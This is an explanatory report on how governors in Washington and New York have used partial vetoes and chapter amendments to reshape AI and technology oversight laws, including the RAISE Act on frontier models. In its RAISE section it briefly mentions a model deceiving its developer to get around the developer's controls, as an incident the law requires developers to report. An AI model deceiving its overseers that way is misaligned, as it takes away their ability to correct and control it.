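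The clean fuels bill required suppliers to lower the carbon intensity of the fuel they sold, but subsection 8 of section 3 barred the state from imposing obligations until a later act raised the gas tax by at least five cents a gallon. Inslee vetoed only that subsection. His message, printed with the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Third Substitute House Bill 1091* (2021), relied on *Lowry* and called the subsection a de facto section. He argued that the delay affected at least five other sections, that effective dates this broad normally have their own section, and that legislators could only have put this one inside section 3 to prevent a veto.

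The Climate Commitment Act, the cap-and-trade bill, had its trigger in section 22, alongside a statement of what companies had to do to comply. Inslee vetoed the whole section, writing that its other contents duplicated rules elsewhere in the act and mentioning the delay only briefly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Legislature v. Inslee… Again* (2021) describes this veto as plainly within his powers but identifies some risk that the missing compliance language would cause trouble later. Inslee also struck references to section 22 from four other sections. On a strict reading he had no power to do that, since each reference was less than an entire section. The legislature did not challenge those deletions.

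The legislature did challenge the other two sets of vetoes, suing on December 20, 2021, with the support of both parties' leaders in both houses. It asked the court to restore the words Inslee had removed, according to Northwest News Network's *Once again, Washington lawmakers sue Inslee over vetoes* (2021). After the November ruling, Inslee could no longer defend the budget vetoes. He conceded that they were invalid, and a judge signed an order recording this on March 24, 2022.

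The argument over the clean fuels bill was closer, and the court seems never to have decided it. In 2022 Democrats passed a transportation package that did not raise the gas tax and that rewrote the clean fuels law without the trigger. Inslee signed it on March 25. The Daily Herald's *Lawmakers' latest legal fight with Inslee nears a quiet end* reported that the House speaker considered the remaining claim largely moot and that the Senate's Republican leader saw little point in going on. It therefore remains unsettled whether a delay that governs a whole act can be a section of its own. The question could easily arise with an AI law that has a delayed start, as Washington's chatbot law does.

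### What happens to the words when a veto is invalid

As in Wisconsin, when a court invalidates a partial veto, the words the governor tried to remove are law as the legislature passed them, and the rest of the bill, which the governor approved, stays in force. The legislature gets its text back without the two-thirds majority needed for an override.

Courts can restore vetoed text years after a law takes effect. The motorcycle dealership law took effect in July 1985 without the 20 struck passages, and dealers and manufacturers had only the shortened text to go by until the Supreme Court voided those vetoes in November 1988. The ruling on the fuel sentence came more than four months after the 2019–21 budget period ended, when the sentence had no future grants to govern. If the trigger in the clean fuels law had been restored, however, the program would have had to wait for a gas tax increase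 or a new act. A company subject to a partly vetoed AI law could likewise have a reporting duty that seems to be gone but that a court might restore.

### Predictable, but easy to exploit

The present rule is easy to apply. A governor's lawyers can tell from the section numbers what the governor may strike, while the trial judge in the motorcycle case could not tell even after studying each clause. The rule also keeps judges from deciding which parts of a bill belong together, a decision that looks a lot like legislating.

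The same rule lets drafters protect a clause by putting it in a larger section that the governor wants to keep. The Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2021) concluded that the 2021 decision would make this easier. Governor Bob Ferguson could not veto the advertising tax by itself in 2025 because it was part of a larger section. He made only one partial veto to that year's tax bills, although Makings notes that he acknowledged they would have unintended consequences.

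*Lowry* guards only against extreme cases, and of the governors in these disputes, only Lowry kept a veto because of it. The two triggers of 2021 set the same policy, but because they were laid out differently, Inslee could remove one without legal difficulty and had to stretch an exception to remove the other. The exception may also encourage governors to try again. According to the Washington Policy Center, when Inslee was later asked about the 2021 defeat, he told Axios that the courts "may favor the governor the next time".

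The main argument for letting governors strike sections is that it discourages logrolling, in which legislators combine measures that could not pass separately. In *Lowry* the court wrote that the item veto lets a governor "disentangle issues" so that each gets attention on its merits, and the 2021 majority applied the same reasoning to partial vetoes generally. The argument works well for the 103 repeals, which had little to do with one another. It is weaker for the gas tax trigger, which had helped to secure moderates' votes for the clean fuels bill. The Senate passed that bill by 26 votes to 23, so two senators changing sides would have defeated it. By striking the trigger, Inslee kept only the parts of the bargain he wanted. Senator Mark Mullet, a Democrat, said that this "poisons the well for all future negotiations" on difficult issues.

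Dolliver and Yu both thought that legislators who object to a veto should override it. The Washington State Attorney General's Office advised in 1973 that the legislature may reconsider each section veto in a bill separately, so legislators can override some and leave others in place. The legislature did not override the 1985 or 2019 vetoes. An override would have required legislators to vote for the vetoed text, and many Democrats who thought Inslee had exceeded his powers shared his climate aims. A lawsuit let them defend the legislature's authority without voting to delay a climate program.

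## What Washington's governors have struck from technology and oversight laws

Most partial vetoes in Washington lead to neither a lawsuit nor an override, so the struck text stays out of the law. For example, SB 6280 restricts how state and local agencies use software that identifies or tracks people by their faces. Governor Jay Inslee signed it on March 31, 2020, but vetoed section 10, which would have created a task force on facial recognition.

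### The facial recognition law

The two houses disagreed over the bill. The Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report ESSB 6280* (2020) records that the Senate did not adopt a first compromise. The bill passed on March 12, 27 to 21 in the Senate and 53 to 43 in the House.

The law requires an agency to justify a facial recognition system in public before using it. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6280* (2020), the agency first files a notice with a "legislative authority", usually the city or county council for a local agency and the state's technology services board for a state one. It then writes an accountability report on what the system does, what data it collects, how often it produces false matches and how it might affect civil rights. The agency must take public comments, hold at least three community meetings and publish the final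 report at least 90 days before using the system. It must update the report every two years. Systems that agencies already had under contract are exempt until the contract comes up for renewal.

Under other sections, if an agency relies on facial recognition for a decision about someone's job, housing or criminal case, a trained person with the power to change the decision must review it. Vendors must allow independent tests for accuracy across race, gender, age and other groups, and must act on any serious differences within 90 days. Except in an emergency, police need a warrant to use the system to track someone continuously or identify people in real time, though a court order is enough when they are looking for a missing person. A match cannot be the only basis for probable cause, and agencies must tell criminal defendants before trial if they used the system on them.

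The task force would have had 21 members. Eight were to come from advocacy organizations for communities that surveillance had historically affected, and four from the legislature. The other nine seats were for law enforcement or other agencies, consumer groups, universities, companies that make facial recognition systems and a business that uses one on its premises. The William D. Ruckelshaus Center, a policy center run by Washington's two largest public universities, was to convene them. The task force was to recommend ways to prevent abuse without discouraging the development of facial recognition, judge whether state law was adequate, and study how accurate the systems were for different groups. Its report was due by September 30, 2021.

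In his veto message, Inslee called the task force's purpose "very important" but wrote that the budget did not fund it. He recommended that the legislature instead engage the Ruckelshaus Center for a "situation assessment", which could inform a task force in a later session. The assessment would also have needed money from the legislature.

The ACLU of Washington, a civil liberties group, had opposed the bill and wanted a moratorium on facial recognition. The veto removed a workgroup that would have given the people most exposed to the technology their largest block of seats in any discussion of it. In the *ACLU-WA Statement on Insufficient Facial Recognition Regulations (SB 6280) Becoming Law*, project manager Jennifer Lee said the ACLU was "extremely disappointed" that the bill had become law, "particularly without a workgroup".

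The rest of the law worked without the section 10 task force. No duty depended on it, and the drafters had left it out of the clause that delayed the other sections until July 1, 2021. But the law has no enforcement clause, and agencies file their accountability reports with many separate councils. After the veto, the law did not assign anyone to review the use of facial recognition across the state.

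Still, the task force would have provided weak oversight. Its report was due three months after agencies' duties began, too early to learn much from how agencies carried them out, and its section would have expired a year later. The veto removed mainly advice, including a study of accuracy that nobody else had to do.

There is little sign that the legislature commissioned the assessment Inslee suggested. The closest later work came from the Washington State Artificial Intelligence Task Force, which legislators created in 2024. Its subjects included policing, and its members included an ACLU of Washington official. The task force's *Artificial Intelligence Task Force Interim Report* (2025) recommended that police publicly disclose their use of AI and that officers confirm they have checked any report AI helped to write. None of the task force's eleven recommendations deals specifically with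 facial recognition.

### Why the 2024 task force survived

Bob Ferguson, then the state's attorney general, requested the AI task force, according to its first report (Washington State Artificial Intelligence Task Force, 2024). Senator Joe Nguyen, who had also sponsored the facial recognition law, was the lead sponsor of the bill, SB 5838. Inslee signed it on March 18, 2024, without vetoing any part of it.

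Both bills put four legislators on a temporary body with seats for advocates, industry and academics, and both set a deadline for its final report. The most important difference is in the first words of the section that creates the body. Under the 2020 bill, the Ruckelshaus Center "must establish" a task force. In the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5838* (2024), the task force exists "subject to the availability of amounts appropriated for this specific purpose". If the legislature had provided no money, the 2024 section would have created nothing and left no agency with unfunded work, so Inslee's 2020 objection could not have applied to it.

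The 2024 bill was also much harder to veto in part. Its three sections contain findings, the task force and an emergency clause. Vetoing the task force section would have left nothing of substance, so Inslee could in effect only sign the bill or reject it. The facial recognition task force, by contrast, was one section of a long bill that worked without it.

The outcomes also differed for other reasons. The attorney general's office had asked for the 2024 task force and agreed to staff it, and the House passed the bill 68 to 28. The legislature evidently funded the work, since the task force met for two years. The funding condition would have mattered most if the money had not come, so its success in 2024 is only weak evidence that such wording protects an oversight body.

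The 19-member task force delivered its final report on July 1, 2026. Its eight subcommittees met more than 75 times, and it sent draft recommendations to more than 300 stakeholders (Washington Attorney General's Office, 2026). Legislators introduced bills on eight of its eleven recommendations and have enacted four in whole or in part. The four concern companion chatbots, AI use in approving medical treatment, police disclosure of AI use, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The task force also commissioned three research studies, including a survey of workers and a review of existing AI law.

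One of those four is doubtful evidence of influence. The task force did not vote to recommend regulating companion chatbots until April 24, 2026, six weeks after the legislature passed HB 2225, the chatbot law, though its members may have shaped the bill informally. Even so, the task force produced a steady supply of proposals that legislators used. The 2020 task force might have done the same for facial recognition, on a smaller scale.

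### How often governors strike part of a bill

Partial vetoes are uncommon in Washington and have become rarer. In the table below, the figures through 2025 are from the Washington State Legislature's *Legislative tabular history* (2025). Those for 2026 are from *Governor Ferguson Veto Update 2026* (Hedrick, 2026), written by a lobbyist for a Spokane business group.

| Year | Bills partly vetoed | Share of bills passed | Bills vetoed whole |
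|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 14 | 4.5% | 2 |
| 2019 | 19 | 4.1% | 2 |
| 2020 | 14 | 3.7% | 24 |
| 2021 | 16 | 4.8% | 2 |
| 2022 | 12 | 4.0% | 6 |
| 2023 | 22 | 4.6% | 2 |
| 2024 | 6 | 1.8% | 0 |
| 2025 | 9 | 2.1% | 1 |
| 2026 | 7 | 2.6% | 0 |

The average since 1980 is 7.1%, and from 1980 to 1995 it was 9.5%. In every year of the table except 2020, governors vetoed part of a bill more often than a whole one. In 2020, just after the pandemic hit state finances, Inslee vetoed 24 bills outright. He also struck two sections of a law creating an Office of Equity, along with the money to set it up, according to a list by WRPA (2020), the state's parks and recreation association. The rest of that law survived, and by 2022 the budget was assigning work to the office.

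In 2026 the legislature passed 268 bills by Hedrick's count. (The Washington State Legislature's *2026 Bills Passed 7th Cutoff* (2026) lists 267.) Governor Ferguson partly vetoed seven. Three of these were budgets, so he partly vetoed only four of about 265 policy bills, or 1.5%.

Ferguson struck five sections from those four bills, and two of the cuts concerned oversight or study. HB 1903 created a low-income energy assistance program, and section 4 required the Department of Commerce to set up an advisory group for it. Ferguson (2026) explained in his veto message that the bill delayed the program until the legislature funded it but exempted section 4 from the delay. The group would therefore have had to start work immediately, without funding and before the program existed. He supported the group's role, but wrote that Commerce had lost about 10% of its budget and could not absorb the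 work.

The other was section 3 of SB 6246, on industrial emissions. It would have required the Department of Ecology to hire an independent contractor to study whether the state's climate rules were driving emissions and jobs elsewhere. The legislature had funded most of the bill but not the study, which would have cost about $1.5 million. Ferguson (2026) repeated the wording of the HB 1903 message, that legislators "must include adequate funding" when they give agencies work.

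The remaining cuts were more technical. Ferguson struck an emergency clause from HB 2215, on fuel suppliers' climate obligations, because the new rules did not begin until January 2027 (Washington Governor's Office, 2026). Hedrick reports that a propane industry association had raised the issue. The veto also made a referendum on the law possible. Ferguson had struck an emergency clause from a dental insurance bill in 2025 for a similar reason. In SB 6113, a tax bill, he removed a section that conflicted with another new law, after the chairs of the transportation committees asked him to. He also removed a tax waiver program from the bill, which Hedrick describes as duplicative and likely to cost $500,000 to run.

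None of the five cuts removed a duty on a private company. Hedrick calls Ferguson's vetoes "limited, technical, and narrowly tailored" and sees no philosophical disagreement with the legislature in them. This assessment is fair for the policy bills but less so for the budget.

### Oversight in the budget

Legislators often use a budget proviso to order a study, create a work group or require an agency to report. The governor can strike a proviso by itself, so an oversight duty in a budget is much easier to remove than one inside a larger section of a policy bill.

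The closest example to AI oversight is from April 1, 2022, when Inslee vetoed a proviso in that year's operating budget. It would have directed the state's chief information officer to write universal requirements by June 30 for agencies that wanted to buy or build automated decision systems, which use data and algorithms to make or assist decisions. By January 1, 2023, every agency would also have had to submit an inventory of the systems it already used. According to the Washington Governor's Office (2022), Inslee considered the timeline infeasible when the chief information officer's office had urgent technology threats to deal with.

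Inslee instead directed the state's technology agency to write guidance and conduct a preliminary inventory by November 30, 2023. Agencies would therefore get guidance instead of requirements, and the inventory came due almost eleven months later. A governor can also withdraw such a direction at any time. Inslee's objection was reasonable because the three-month deadline was very short, but he could have addressed it without replacing binding rules with guidance.

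In the same budget, Inslee vetoed the section creating a Broadband Deployment Task Force, which legislators would have chaired and the Department of Commerce would have staffed. He objected that the executive branch should not staff a legislative task force. He then vetoed the money for the staff because it was no longer needed, whereas usually a body is lost because its funding was cut first.

He struck four other advisory bodies from that budget. A work group on clean energy jobs had no funding, and a task force on involuntary treatment had too little time. A task force on criminal justice data and a work group on behavioral health had some money, but not enough to finish by their deadlines. Inslee also thought a different office should convene the data task force. He removed a requirement that health agencies report technology budget details each July, which he considered redundant.

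Ferguson's 2026 operating budget vetoes were similarly mixed. The Washington Governor's Office (2026) lists 25. Four removed money for bills that had failed to pass. In vetoing a family reading program and a grant to prevent retail crime, Ferguson wrote that the state's finances required "tough choices". Most of the rest concerned accounting errors, deadlines or instructions that he considered unworkable.

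Some of the instructions Ferguson vetoed would have given legislators more control over state technology projects. One would have set new rules for the public dashboard that tracks those projects, including that projected spending stay within the budget for each fund and year. Ferguson supported more transparency but objected that agencies need to move money between years when schedules change. He vetoed a matching rule for the state's technology investment pool. Another proviso would have required the Health Care Authority to have the technology services board approve a detailed plan for an electronic health records project before going ahead. Ferguson called the plan "unnecessarily detailed and burdensome" and noted that the executive branch had already chosen its preferred option. He added that the legislature had not funded the plan, though this was clearly not his main objection.

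He also struck an instruction on how to present a reorganization of the social services department in his next budget proposal, reasoning that governors decide what goes in their own proposals. Hedrick lists this veto as a response to legislative overreach, which does not fit well with his view that there were no disagreements of principle.

A budget veto can also help an oversight body. In the 2026 budget, legislators cut funding for the staff who run a council that coordinates the state's response to climate change. Ferguson vetoed the cut, partly because state law still required the department to convene the council. The council's own statute gave it a legal claim on the governor that a one-off budget proviso would not have.

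### The 2026 AI laws

Washington passed two substantial AI laws in 2026, and Ferguson signed both unchanged. HB 1170 requires large AI companies to mark images, video and audio that their systems create or alter, for example with a watermark or data in the file, as far as this is commercially and technically reasonable. They must also offer tools for detecting such content. The bill, which had stalled in a House committee in 2025, takes effect in February 2027.

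HB 2225, which takes effect in January 2027, covers companion chatbots, AI systems that mimic human conversation and build continuing relationships with users. Operators must tell users at the start that they are talking to a machine, and repeat this every three hours, or every hour for minors. They must also prevent the chatbot from using manipulative techniques to deepen a minor's emotional attachment. Operators need a procedure for recognizing users who express suicidal thoughts and referring them to help, and must publish how many such referrals they made in the previous year.

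According to Axios' *Washington to require AI labels and set limits on chatbots*, the Washington Liability Reform Coalition wrote to Ferguson asking him to veto part of HB 2225 because the bill lets private individuals sue. The coalition argued that companies trying to comply in good faith would face uncertainty if lawsuits, rather than a regulator's rules, defined the standards. Ferguson signed the bill anyway.

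It is not clear that the governor could have done quite what the coalition wanted. HB 2225 makes a violation an unfair or deceptive act under the state's Consumer Protection Act, which both the attorney general and private parties can enforce, according to the law firm Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*. If the bill does this in a single section, as Washington laws commonly do, vetoing that section would have removed the attorney general's enforcement along with the private lawsuits and left the duties with no obvious penalty. Keeping only public enforcement would then have required new text from the legislature.

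Ferguson also had little reason to agree. He linked the law to teenagers in distress who had turned to chatbots and later killed themselves, and private lawsuits were one of the main ways to enforce it. The propane association's request over HB 2215 was much easier to grant, because the emergency clause did not affect what that law required.

Neither AI law appears to create a new office, council or study. Both mostly impose duties on companies and provide ways to enforce them, and Washington's governors have seldom used the section veto on such provisions in recent years. The main exception is Inslee's removal of the delayed start from the 2021 clean fuels bill, which made the companies' duties begin sooner.

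### Whether money is the real reason

Governors explained eight cuts to task forces, boards and advisory groups in their veto messages from 2020, 2022 and 2026 and in one 2025 veto. In four cases the governor objected that there was no funding: the facial recognition task force, the clean energy work group, the HB 1903 advisory group, and the 2025 enlargement of the state's clemency board. In two others the objection was too little money to meet the deadline. Governors cut the broadband and involuntary treatment task forces for other reasons. This small sample leaves out the unfunded bodies that governors allowed to stand, so it cannot show how risky it is to leave a body unfunded.

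The clemency case is the best evidence that a governor who cites a lack of funding can be sincere. Ferguson wrote that he intended to seek the money in the next budget. MyNorthwest's *Lack of funding prompts WA governor to veto part of clemency bill* reports that the bill's sponsor, Representative Roger Goodman, said the governor's office had only discovered the missing staff position when it reviewed the bill, and expected a delay of a few months. Goodman promised to appropriate the money in 2026. He seems to have attributed the veto to a mistake by the legislature.

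The explanation is incomplete in other cases, such as the SB 6246 study. The study would have cost nothing until 2028, after the two-year budget that legislators were amending had ended. A later legislature could have funded or repealed it, so Ferguson did not have to act in 2026. His repeated wording supports the view that he was probably less concerned about that year's cash than about legislators' habit of assigning work without funding it. That concern is consistent with his request, as attorney general, for a task force whose law was conditional on funding.

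The amounts are also tiny. The Washington Research Council's *Washington’s fiscal situation prompts vetoes of just $800,000 from the operating budget* compares that figure with $80.2 billion in appropriations for 2025–27, which exceeded revenue by $4.9 billion. Cutting advisory groups could not balance such a budget, but they are easy to cut. An unfunded body has no money to lose, usually has its own section, and often has no organized interest to fight for it. Governors can veto funded items too. Ferguson vetoed an $80,000 study of housing for older people that legislators had funded, citing the state's finances and federal cuts, the Washington State Standard reported.

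Legislators share the responsibility because they write the budget. In 2020 they ordered the Ruckelshaus Center to run a task force, then passed a budget that did not fund it. The governor vetoed the order, but signing it would not have funded the task force.

The next AI body in Washington may go through the same process. The AI task force's final recommendations include a permanent advisory body on AI and emerging technology, and the section creating the task force expires on June 30, 2027. A permanent body would need continuing funds from a legislature that has been cutting agency budgets. If legislators proposed the body in its own bill, the governor might veto the whole bill, as Ferguson did in May 2025 with HB 1108, which created a task force on housing costs and was the only bill he vetoed outright that year. If they added the body to a broader AI bill, he could strike its section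 and sign the rest.

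## Changes a governor obtains in exchange for signing

A New York governor who dislikes part of a policy bill can veto the whole bill or persuade legislators to agree to a chapter amendment, a follow-up bill that changes the law. The governor cannot strike a section, as Washington's governor can. The chapter amendment to the RAISE Act, New York's law on the largest AI models, removed a ban on releasing dangerous models and added an oversight office. Governors in some other states can formally propose changes to a bill through an amendatory veto.

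### From veto threat to second bill

The governor's bargaining power comes partly from timing. The forum post *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act* explains that New York's legislature passes many of its bills by June but by custom sends each one to the governor only when the governor asks for it. The governor then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to act. Governors tend to leave controversial bills until December, so legislators may see the governor's terms only days before the deadline.

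Legislators are also unlikely to override a veto. According to New York Focus' *Here’s Every Bill That Kathy Hochul Vetoed in 2025* (2025), overrides are "unheard of in Albany", even though about 60 of the bills that Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed that year had passed unanimously. A sponsor who refuses the governor's terms will probably end up without a law.

Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”*, a guide by a group that campaigns for open government, describes the rest of the process. The governor, the Assembly speaker, the Senate majority leader, the bill's sponsors and their staffs negotiate in private. Once they agree, the governor signs the original bill unchanged and usually describes the promised changes in an approval memorandum, sometimes without specifics. The public sees the new wording when a legislator, usually the original sponsor, introduces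 it in a second bill. The original text remains law until both houses pass the second bill and the governor signs it, normally between January and March.

As far as Reinvent Albany knows, the agreement is only informal. Once the governor has signed, legislators could keep their original text by not passing the agreed changes. The group knows of no case in which they did, probably because they will need the governor's signature on other bills. When Democrats took over the Senate in 2019, they passed six chapter amendments to bills from the previous year. This is weak evidence that a new majority will honor its predecessor's agreements, since the original bills had passed with almost no opposition.

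Some chapter amendments make small changes to a bill, while others reverse its purpose. One of the small changes came in 2022, when the legislature voted to let the state comptroller review certain contracts above $85,000 before agencies signed them, and Hochul signed the bill on condition that the threshold rise to $125,000.

According to New York Focus, Hochul vetoed or negotiated changes to 228 of the 856 bills that passed in 2025, including 140 vetoes. That leaves 88 bills with negotiated changes, or about one in eight of those she signed. The forum post gives two rates for her time in office, one in seven from an earlier New York Focus count and one in three from a RAISE Act sponsor. The 2025 rate is much closer to one in seven.

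### The bill that legislators passed

Both houses of the New York legislature passed the RAISE Act on June 12, 2025. *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025) covered "large developers", companies that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing for such models. It required each of them to write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy, give state officials a nearly complete one on request, and keep records of its tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them.

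The strictest provision barred a developer from releasing a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention.

The bill's sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, had already dropped two other protections before it passed, and the governor was not responsible for those changes. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the first version required third-party audits and protected whistleblowers. Bores's office believed that existing labor law already covered most of the whistleblower provisions.

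### The governor's draft and the final bargain

In the second week of December, Hochul's office sent legislators a draft that replaced the whole bill with text taken almost word for word from California's SB 53. The public learned of it through leaks. *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* (Lapowsky) quotes a source who described the message as "take it or leave it". Legislative leaders would not accept a straight copy, and a veto appeared likely, according to City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025).

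Both sides had sought the governor's support. AI companies had pressed for a law closer to SB 53, and a political group funded by technology investors was running advertisements against Bores, a candidate for Congress. Bores had held a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for Hochul's campaign. Sources told The American Prospect that she had delayed acting on the bill to get as much as possible from both sides. Her spokesperson told Lapowsky that donations had no effect on her decisions.

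Hochul signed the original text on December 19. In a passage of her memorandum reprinted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), she objected that the text imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She wrote that she was signing on the basis of an agreement that included a new office to receive developers' reports. The promised changes became S 8828, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), which repeals the entire original article and replaces it with a new one.

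The first and last columns of this table come from the two bills. The middle column is based on press accounts of a draft that the governor's office did not publish.

| | Passed in June 2025 | Governor's first draft, December 2025 | As amended on March 27, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those that spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models, including some models trained on a larger model's output | SB 53's definitions, with the heavier duties for revenue above $500 million | Any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for revenue above $500 million |
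| Main duties | Safety protocol, safeguards, detailed test records, yearly review | Published safety framework, yearly review, published test results | Published framework, report on each new model, regular summaries of risks from internal use, registration and fees |
| Ban on releasing unsafe models | Yes | No | No |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
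| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Oversight office | None; reports go to the attorney general and the homeland security division | None reported | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Rulemaking power | None | None reported | Yes |
| Effective date | 90th day after becoming law | Not reported | January 1, 2027 |

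### What the state lost

The amendments removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and the duty to put safeguards in place against unreasonable risk. Under the amended law, the attorney general can penalize a large developer for breaking its own published framework. A company that promised not to release a model above some level of risk would have to keep that promise, but each company decides what to promise.

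The switch from computing costs to revenue benefits companies that build powerful models before they sell much. The forum post gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory that could train a frontier model without planning to earn revenue soon. Such a company would still have to publish a basic report on each model and disclose incidents, but the amended penalty section, like SB 53's, names only large frontier developers. The amendments also removed the bill's rule on distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's output. Supporters had aimed the rule at companies such as China's DeepSeek. MultiState nevertheless judges that both versions cover the most advanced developers.

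The amended law kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but narrowed which incidents must be reported. Under the original bill, a developer had to report the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make the model work) if the theft was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under the amended law, it must report a theft only if it causes death or injury. Lapowsky writes that under the governor's draft, which used SB 53's wording, developers would report only after harm had occurred. As an important exception, the final text also requires a report when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

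The amendments reduced the penalties and also took a remedy away from the attorney general. The original bill allowed suits for an injunction, a court order that could have stopped a release, but the amended penalty section mentions only civil penalties. For a company with $500 million in revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's sales. New York's general statute against repeated illegality in business allows injunctions and may partly replace the lost remedy.

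### What the state gained

City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that legislators won back the 72-hour deadline and a rule that starts the clock once a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. They also obtained stricter wording on how detailed a framework must be. Bores said the result proved that SB 53 "is not the ceiling on AI safety".

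The new office is the largest addition. It will collect incident reports from developers and the public and, from 2028, report annually to the governor and legislative leaders. It can also make rules "as needed" to implement the law, which California's Office of Emergency Services has no general power to do under SB 53. Every large developer must file a statement with the office identifying its owners and contacts, and renew it every two years. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

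The office could use its rulemaking power to restore some of what the governor removed. The law mentions rules on sharing safety plans, sending frameworks to the office and supplying more information after an incident. All of these concern information, so the office would probably struggle to justify a rule that banned the release of a model. When Hochul announced the office's first full-time employee in September 2026, she said the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). A shutdown requirement goes well beyond reporting and would be less open to legal challenge in a new statute.

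The law also requires large developers to cover the cost of administering it, in shares that the department sets. An office funded this way is much harder to veto for lack of money, the reason Hochul gave for about half of her 2025 vetoes. That year she rejected an independent advocate for utility customers together with a group of bills creating commissions and task forces, which she said would cost about $30 million that the state had not budgeted.

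By November 2026 the office, now named the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, had opened registration for large developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Attorney General Letitia James had also announced an AI enforcement unit.

### Eight days under the original law

The Senate passed the second bill on January 28, 2026, by 58 votes to 1, and the Assembly followed on March 11. The legislature sent it to Hochul on March 20, and she signed it a week later, according to the timeline in PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. But the original act was due to take effect on March 19, the ninetieth day after it became law.

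Hochul had agreed to sign the original text only on condition that it be replaced, but it appears to have been in force for eight days, including the release ban and the $30 million penalty. There is little sign that anyone tried to enforce it. The second bill then moved the start of the whole act to January 1, 2027.

Even lawyers could find the period between the signing and the promised repeal confusing. Four days after the signing, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) described the new penalties and the financial department's role. It also stated that the law would be enforceable in 90 days, which was true only of the text that the legislature had promised to repeal.

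### The amendatory veto

Chapter amendments are ordinary bills, and New York's constitution gives the governor no special role in writing them. In Illinois, Massachusetts, Montana, New Jersey and Virginia, among other states, the governor can propose changes to a bill through an amendatory veto, which lawyers in New Jersey call a conditional veto. Legislators can accept the changes by a majority vote.

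States differ on what happens if legislators reject the governor's changes. In Massachusetts, the legislature can pass the returned bill again in any form. The governor must then sign or veto it and cannot propose changes a second time. In Illinois, the bill dies unless legislators accept the changes or override the governor by a vote of three fifths of the elected members of each house. Virginia's governor gets the original bill back and must decide whether to sign it.

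Massachusetts used this process in December 2020 for a police reform bill that would have barred most use of facial recognition by public agencies, including the police. Governor Charlie Baker returned the bill with amendments and said he would not sign it with the ban. The House had passed the bill with less than the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto. Legislators wrote a compromise that let police have a facial recognition search run with a court order, or without one in an emergency. Baker signed the bill on December 31. The law also created a commission to study the technology, much like the one Washington's governor had vetoed nine months earlier.

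In 2013 the New Jersey legislature passed a bill to stop employers from demanding access to workers' personal social media accounts. Governor Chris Christie returned it with changes in May, objecting that it was too broad and would, for example, stop an employer hiring for a marketing job from asking how a candidate used social networks. His changes also removed the right of workers and applicants to sue. Both houses accepted them, and Christie signed the amended bill in August. The law still banned employers from demanding access, but it left enforcement to the state labor commissioner, with penalties of up to $1,000 for a first violation and $2,500 for later ones.

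Christie's change resembles the one the liability coalition wanted for Washington's chatbot law in 2026. A governor with an amendatory veto could have proposed it, but Governor Ferguson had no such power.

### Deleting compared with rewriting

Unlike a section veto, both kinds of bargain can add text, so they suit objections about scope like Newsom's to SB 1047. They also allow much larger changes than a section veto does. For example, Hochul's first draft replaced every line of the RAISE Act.

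A section veto would not have helped her much. The RAISE bill had three sections: a title, the entire new article and an effective date. Under Washington's rules, the governor could have struck the whole article or kept all of it. She could not have removed only the release ban, because it was one of several subdivisions on developers' duties within that article.

The three methods also differ in how much the public can see. A governor in Washington must publish reasons for each section veto, and readers can compare the struck text with what remains. With an amendatory veto, the governor's proposed wording is public before legislators vote on it, though leaders may still negotiate in private, as they presumably did in Massachusetts. In New York, the agreed text of the RAISE amendments did not appear until January, more than two weeks after the signing. Without the leaks, few people would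 have known what the governor first asked for.

Legislators can undo a section veto by overriding it, and in Washington they can sometimes win the text back in court. They can defeat an amendatory veto by refusing the changes, but they risk losing the bill. Either house of New York's legislature can stop a chapter amendment by refusing to pass the second bill, which leaves the original law in force. Reversing the amendment after it becomes law is harder, because restoring the old text takes a third bill, which the governor can veto.

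### Whether the bargain is worth making

Reinvent Albany criticizes the practice but accepts that chapter amendments can repair drafting errors, remove requirements that agencies or companies could not meet, and fix a flaw before a court finds it. They are faster than starting again. Unlike a section veto, the process ends with a vote in both houses on the final text. In the RAISE case, the process gave companies one set of definitions in two large states. Tech:NYC (2025), the local industry group, welcomed this as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy".

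Reinvent Albany, however, argues that governors use chapter amendments to gut popular bills without the headlines of a veto, since journalists are less likely to cover a complicated rewrite. The legislature's votes on these amendments are also less of a check than they seem, because leaders have already promised the result and rejecting it would damage members' relations with a governor who will decide on their other bills.

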